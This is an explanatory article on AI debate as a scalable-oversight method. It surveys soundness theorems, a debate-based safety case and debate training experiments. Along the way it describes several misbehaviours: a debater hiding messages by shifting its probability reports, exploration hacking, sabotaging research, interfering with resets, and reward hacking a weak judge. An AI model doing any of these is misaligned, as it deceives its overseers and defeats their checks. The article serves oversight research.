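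One restriction is that the computation must be *ε-robust*, meaning its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover runs the computation, lists every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents later changes. The prover then gives a short proof that some list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and asks the human those questions.

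If at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the output is still right. If more are wrong, the chance that the verifier misses all of them is at most 1/e², about 13.5%. For ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 human judgements, however long the list is, and about 460 would bring the chance of a miss below 1%. This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power, since a prover with unlimited power could forge the fingerprint. Another version is secure even against unlimited provers, but the verifier's work grows with the number of questions.

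Robustness resembles stability in that a computation that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, as Li and colleagues point out. But the two methods suit different tasks, because Li's Alice can invent her breakdown as the debate proceeds, while Chen's verifier needs the whole program in advance. To check a contract with Chen's method, somebody would first have to specify every question to ask about it. Nobody has such a program for many of the tasks that make scalable oversight necessary, and Chen and colleagues list tasks of this kind as an open problem.

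Some theorists suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. UK AISI had asked for a theorem along these lines, showing how to make fragile arguments in ordinary language stable, as error correction makes computers reliable. Redundancy helps only if the mistakes are independent, and people often share biases. AISI lists telling independent evidence from correlated evidence as a separate problem, and none of these results solves it.

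The other restriction is that all the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a prover who has committed to a false set of answers will almost certainly fail a test at one random point. One oracle query is then enough, even if the computation is fragile. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Li and colleagues, because the oracle is no longer a black box.

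The method could work for a database, because a standard construction extends a database to a low-degree polynomial. It is harder to see how the method would work for people. The random point usually falls between the encodings of real questions, so the verifier would be asking a person something that isn't a question. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

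### True verdicts with a hidden message

Even a sound protocol leaves debaters some freedom, because there is usually more than one honest way to win. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) ask what a debater could do with that freedom. They work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and wrote the paper with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

They define *task-admissible latent optimisation* as pursuing a hidden goal while keeping performance on the official task above some threshold. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants people to blame neglected maintenance. It can win with true evidence chosen to make the maintenance crew look responsible.

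Holland and colleagues analyse a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice works through a computation bit by bit and reports the probability that each bit is 1. Bob makes his own estimate and disputes hers if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because both estimates come from random samples. Alice can therefore signal the value of a hidden bit by shifting all her reports slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other.

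If the shift is less than an eighth of Bob's tolerance, her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes. Meanwhile, the information she conveys grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until it reaches a constant fraction of the secret.

This channel is slow in the paper's model. For the least sensitive computations that the theorem covers, the shift must stay below 1/2400. Ignoring an unspecified constant, Alice would need nearly six million steps to convey one hidden bit. The channel could be much faster in ordinary language, because a choice between two equally good sentences carries a bit.

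As a partial remedy, Bob may also object when Alice's reports drift in one direction over a window of recent steps. He needs a window of 256 steps to catch a shift of an eighth of his tolerance, and 1,024 steps to catch a shift of a sixteenth. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her reports that far wins at most 1 time in 150. But the test measures the average deviation, so an Alice who alternated the direction of her shifts in a prearranged pattern could keep that average near zero. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied.

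The paper is relevant to what UK AISI calls *unexploitable search*, the problem of stopping a model from using its choice among acceptable answers for some other purpose, such as leaving hidden messages for later misbehaviour. AISI wants a method that restricts such choices or proves that the model isn't using them this way. Holland and colleagues show that debate has this problem even when the verdict is right.

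### Can AI do the theory?

Irving is betting on AI systems at Resolution partly because proofs can be checked. He told 80,000 Hours that this may make theory easier to automate than experiments, since it gives a model a clear reward to train on. He imagines people looking for good definitions while AI systems generate conjectures and either prove them or find counterexamples. If the right definitions turn out to be fairly simple, he thinks parts of the theory could advance in six months or a year.

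AI systems can prove hard theorems in complexity theory. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing a quantity called the permanent of an n-by-n matrix takes more than any polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lower bound grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp((log n)^(5/4)). Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the theorem the year's most important result in the field so far.

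In October, AI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Theorists had often used the hypothesis to argue that known algorithms were close to the best possible. A proof that AISI's construction of the estimator needs exponential time can no longer assume it. The refutation doesn't affect Li and colleagues' lower bound, which is on the number of questions to an oracle and doesn't depend on any assumption about running time.

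These problems had precise statements long before AI solved them, and a proof checker needs a precise statement. A proof can also pass the checker without anyone understanding it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. Lean could check the proof of a theorem about debate, but people would still have to judge whether the definitions describe real debaters and human judges.

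Irving made a similar point about alignment research in general in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), written with colleagues, and he explained the argument to 80,000 Hours. When capabilities work goes wrong, it produces a weak model, which developers notice and fix, but if alignment goes wrong in a very capable model, they may not get a second attempt. AI systems could therefore automate many experiments on current models without finding out when today's methods will stop working.

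The experimental evidence so far comes from alignment failures that can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can score, and cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

The error in the 2025 prover-estimator preprint involved both proving a result and choosing a definition. A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected the faulty proof. But replacing conditional probabilities with marginal ones in the definition of stability was a choice about what should count as a robust argument, and Lean cannot check whether that choice fits the arguments people make.

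## Would a soundness proof carry over to real training?

A soundness proof applies to a theoretical game, so a developer who wanted to rely on one would also have to show that a trained model plays that game well and continues to do so once deployed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote while at AISI, sets out what the developer would have to argue.

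Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. One danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The argument that it won't do so rests on four claims:

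1. Training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong.
3. Its error rate does not drift upwards in deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate the errors that remain.

If their assumptions hold, the theorems about prover-estimator debate support the second claim. They also support part of the first by showing that a good enough Bob exists. The rest of the argument needs other evidence, and Buhl and colleagues concede that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

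### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Training has to find a good enough Bob from rewards alone, and Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that it can. Efficient algorithms find the equilibria of Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is far too large to write out this way. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) noted a similar gap in learning theory. Gradient descent provably converges when the loss landscape is convex, like a single bowl, but modern neural networks have non-convex landscapes.

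Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question whether opposing debaters learn well. Earlier theory mostly assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides, but in this model they know only a set of rules that the judge might be using. Each round they receive a question, argue about it and see the judge's verdict, but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opponents cannot learn to answer correctly, while two debaters who cooperate in probing the judge succeed after a constant number of mistakes. These are worst cases, but they show that a winning strategy can exist without being learnable. Cooperation isn't an obvious remedy, because it assumes that both debaters want the right answer, and debate is supposed to work without that assumption.

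In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate itself. Alice and Bob started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters and debated questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with passages of several thousand words. Stronger models from OpenAI and Google stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated Bob at every iteration and Alice at every fifth, following the theory that Bob should adapt to each version of Alice.

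Neither debater learned much in up to 100 iterations. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the starting model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims were barely related to the claim she was defending, and Bob's probabilities stayed near one half.

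Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium may not be learnable by gradient descent, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They trained Bob directly on the judge's verdicts about subclaims, which is easier than learning from the game's rewards, and he still didn't improve. That points to weak models and noisy verdicts more than to bad incentives. Bob wouldn't have to estimate probabilities under Li and colleagues' later protocol, in which honesty is a dominant strategy, but Alice would still have to produce sensible subclaims.

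A more capable model might deliberately keep training from reaching equilibrium. Suppose both debaters know a good counterargument that they don't want people to learn about. If neither ever uses it, training never rewards it, and the reward curves flatten as if the game had converged. Buhl and colleagues guess that this kind of exploration hacking is the main way training would settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium, though they admit this is "mostly a hunch".

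One test Buhl and colleagues propose is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, he probably had no strong rebuttals left to discover. The test is weaker if Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, because Bob may keep avoiding the same arguments. Another idea is to take many samples from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much reward a full search should find. The researchers have no robust method yet, but they are optimistic because the goal is fairly concrete. A developer would only need to show that the model isn't passing up substantial reward, without having to define or detect scheming.

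### Is equilibrium play right?

Buhl and colleagues argue for the second claim by imagining a procedure, M, that follows every branch of an argument and has a real or simulated person judge every endpoint. M has far too many branches to run in practice. A theorem can show that debate reaches M's answers, to within small errors, with far less work. Whether those answers are true is beyond the theorem's scope, because it depends on how people judge and what kinds of argument they find convincing.

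Stability is one of the open questions, and Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence about it blank. The 2025 preprint had a theorem that a majority vote over many pieces of evidence makes an argument stable if the pieces are independent.

A 2026 forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, analyzes what happens when errors in the evidence are correlated. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of many pieces is almost never wrong. But if every piece relies on the same flawed source, they are all wrong together 10% of the time, however many there are. Spot checks of single items would show the same 10% error rate in both cases. Even if the correlation between any two errors is only 0.01, the majority can still be wrong about 0.6% of the time in the worst case, no matter how much evidence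 is added.

This calculation is correct, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped the voting theorem from the July 2026 revision, and their corrected definition of stability already allows for correlated doubts. The objection still applies to conclusions drawn from a stable claim. Suppose 99 studies all support a drug, and all used the same contaminated samples. "Most studies support the drug" is then true and stable, and an honest Alice can defend it. The mistake is to infer that the drug works, and the stability condition does not check that inference. The revised paper still warns that anyone who uses voting to stabilise an argument needs independent evidence for *safety*, and that the protocol cannot verify independence. The forum post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates, but notes that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first.

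Human error can make M wrong even when the argument is stable. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of the protocol, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who find any gloomy-sounding claim improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she can steer the debate towards claims that trigger this bias. If Bob defends himself by predicting the judge's verdicts instead of the truth, Alice can still catch him either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself, because a biased judge's verdicts needn't be consistent. Irving agreed that this is a big issue and gave the example of automated safety research, where many organisations plan to use scalable oversight and where "people love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes.

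Lechner and colleagues show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels lead a good learner to make roughly k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. In the debate problems they construct, a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes in total, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. If d is 20 and the judge errs in 1% of rounds, the learner could be wrong in roughly 20% of them, ignoring an unspecified constant. These are again worst cases. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training and worry only about systematic ones.

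Developers could measure how often human judges err on mathematics problems with known answers, but the error rate may be different on questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues expect a model to simulate the human judge during most of training, and that model could misrepresent how people would judge, deliberately or not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one such difference between people and models. If that difference holds generally, experiments with weak AI judges understate how much debate would help people.

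Some problems come from the form of the argument. Alice could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next, and a human who sees only the last claim wouldn't notice. A model may also learn things from many examples, such as which experiment looks promising, that it can't support with a step-by-step argument. Lechner and colleagues suspect that most of AI's advantage over people will come from learned knowledge of this kind rather than computing power. If so, debate might not reward some of the most useful things a model has learned.

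The soundness theorem also assumes that Bob can use whatever Alice knows. Irving thinks this is achievable if the two are similar models and Bob can see either Alice's reasoning or the context she worked from. For a mathematics question, that context is just the question, but for an agent that has spent 12 hours running experiments, it would include everything the agent did and saw, and Bob would have to understand all of it.

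### Can the deployment tolerate the errors?

Even a model at equilibrium could behave differently in deployment, either because the tasks are new or because it was only pretending during training. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose continuing the debates about the model's answers and actions throughout deployment, and regularly updating the model with the same reward as before. This limits drift only after it has begun, so it works only where a few bad actions between updates can do little harm.

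The argument for the fourth claim relies on the assumption that every error does as much damage as it could. Safety then depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research, and how many the agent can take in one run. With ε at 0.01, the equilibrium theorem allows up to 5% of answers to be wrong. If that rate applied to actions, an agent that took 1,000 actions in a run could take 50 bad ones on average, so the argument would hold only if sabotage needed well over 50. The agent's final paper would also have to pass several further debates.

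More training can't remove this dependence on the setting. If no single decision can cause a loss greater than L, and retraining lags k decisions behind, the total loss over T decisions is on the order of Lk√T + LεT. The first term grows more slowly than T, but the second grows in proportion to T, so L has to be small.

The resets are meant to keep bad actions from adding up across runs. Buhl and colleagues note that an agent might interfere with the resets, or that successive runs might coordinate without communicating because they share the same underlying model. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that he distrusts a related argument, that models trained on tasks lasting a week or a month won't learn to pursue multi-year takeovers. A long plan can consist of short steps, including writing the plan itself.

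Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in a low-stakes setting. They hope that earlier systems, under careful restrictions, could do much of the alignment research needed for later ones.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes, whose experiments had uncovered obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 announcement of prover-estimator debate. She called it a big accomplishment to formalise the problem well enough to prove meaningful things about it. But she didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate, and she found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 revision kept the title, though its abstract describes only mitigating the problem.

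Pfau asked Barnes why people shouldn't change their views, and suggested that she either already knew obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, in which case most other people still had something to learn, or thought the theorem's Bob was too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes's answer was close to the first guess. She said a judge can always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she had posed in 2020 was how to do that without rejecting honest arguments of the same form, and she didn't think the new protocol solved her original examples. In a separate reply, she pointed out that stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be right.

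She seems to be right on the examples, but the protocol does more than ignore suspicious arguments. It rewards honest arguments that are stable, and nobody has to decide in advance which arguments are obfuscated.

Barnes saw two ways recursive debate could still work. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for an arbitrary claim or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Or a protocol might detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if the argument had one.

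Irving agreed with Barnes, and both wanted better experiments. He said that later studies had too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments, and that AISI hoped to run more debates between people and build datasets that would elicit such arguments. Barnes asked for well-trained judges and said debate should produce the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

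Pfau proposed asking whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can present a different valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence that one proof is more natural would look like.

### What debate training has achieved

Between 2022 and 2024, most experiments tested whether debate helped a judge answer reading comprehension questions. Debate could help when the debaters had seen a text that the judge hadn't, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Few of these studies trained the debaters.

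In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to debate solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the rating.) The model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic and argued against the solution before the judge decided. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

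The baseline model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but it matters more that the accuracy lasted, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to fool it faster, but an extra round of debate offset the judge's weakness.

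The success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. In the theorists' terms, this was a failure of completeness caused by a biased judge, since even a correct solution would usually lose. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

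Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a Qwen model and easier problems. Accuracy rose, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model had nearly mastered the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by shortening its hidden reasoning.

Neither experiment tests the prover-estimator theorem. Kenton's debates have one critique and at most one rebuttal, with no recursion or probabilities, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument. Irving told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that models lose accuracy after a couple of adversarial turns, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. He also said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that the oversight methods now in use would work for a superintelligent model.

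The AI companies rely mainly on experiments with their strongest models. Irving thinks their mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but objects that "all of their evidence is not on superintelligence currently". Kenton's experiment partly answers this objection, because the weak judge stands in for people who supervise a stronger system. But the gap between the two models was narrow, since the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself, compared with the trained model's 74.7%.

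Irving uses Go to illustrate what can happen when a model trains for long enough against a weak standard. A program that trains only to beat one fixed opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Researchers could repeat Kenton's experiment with a much wider gap between model and judge, but they would still need problems with known answers to measure the result. They would also have to assume that the result carries over to the questions for which people need debate.
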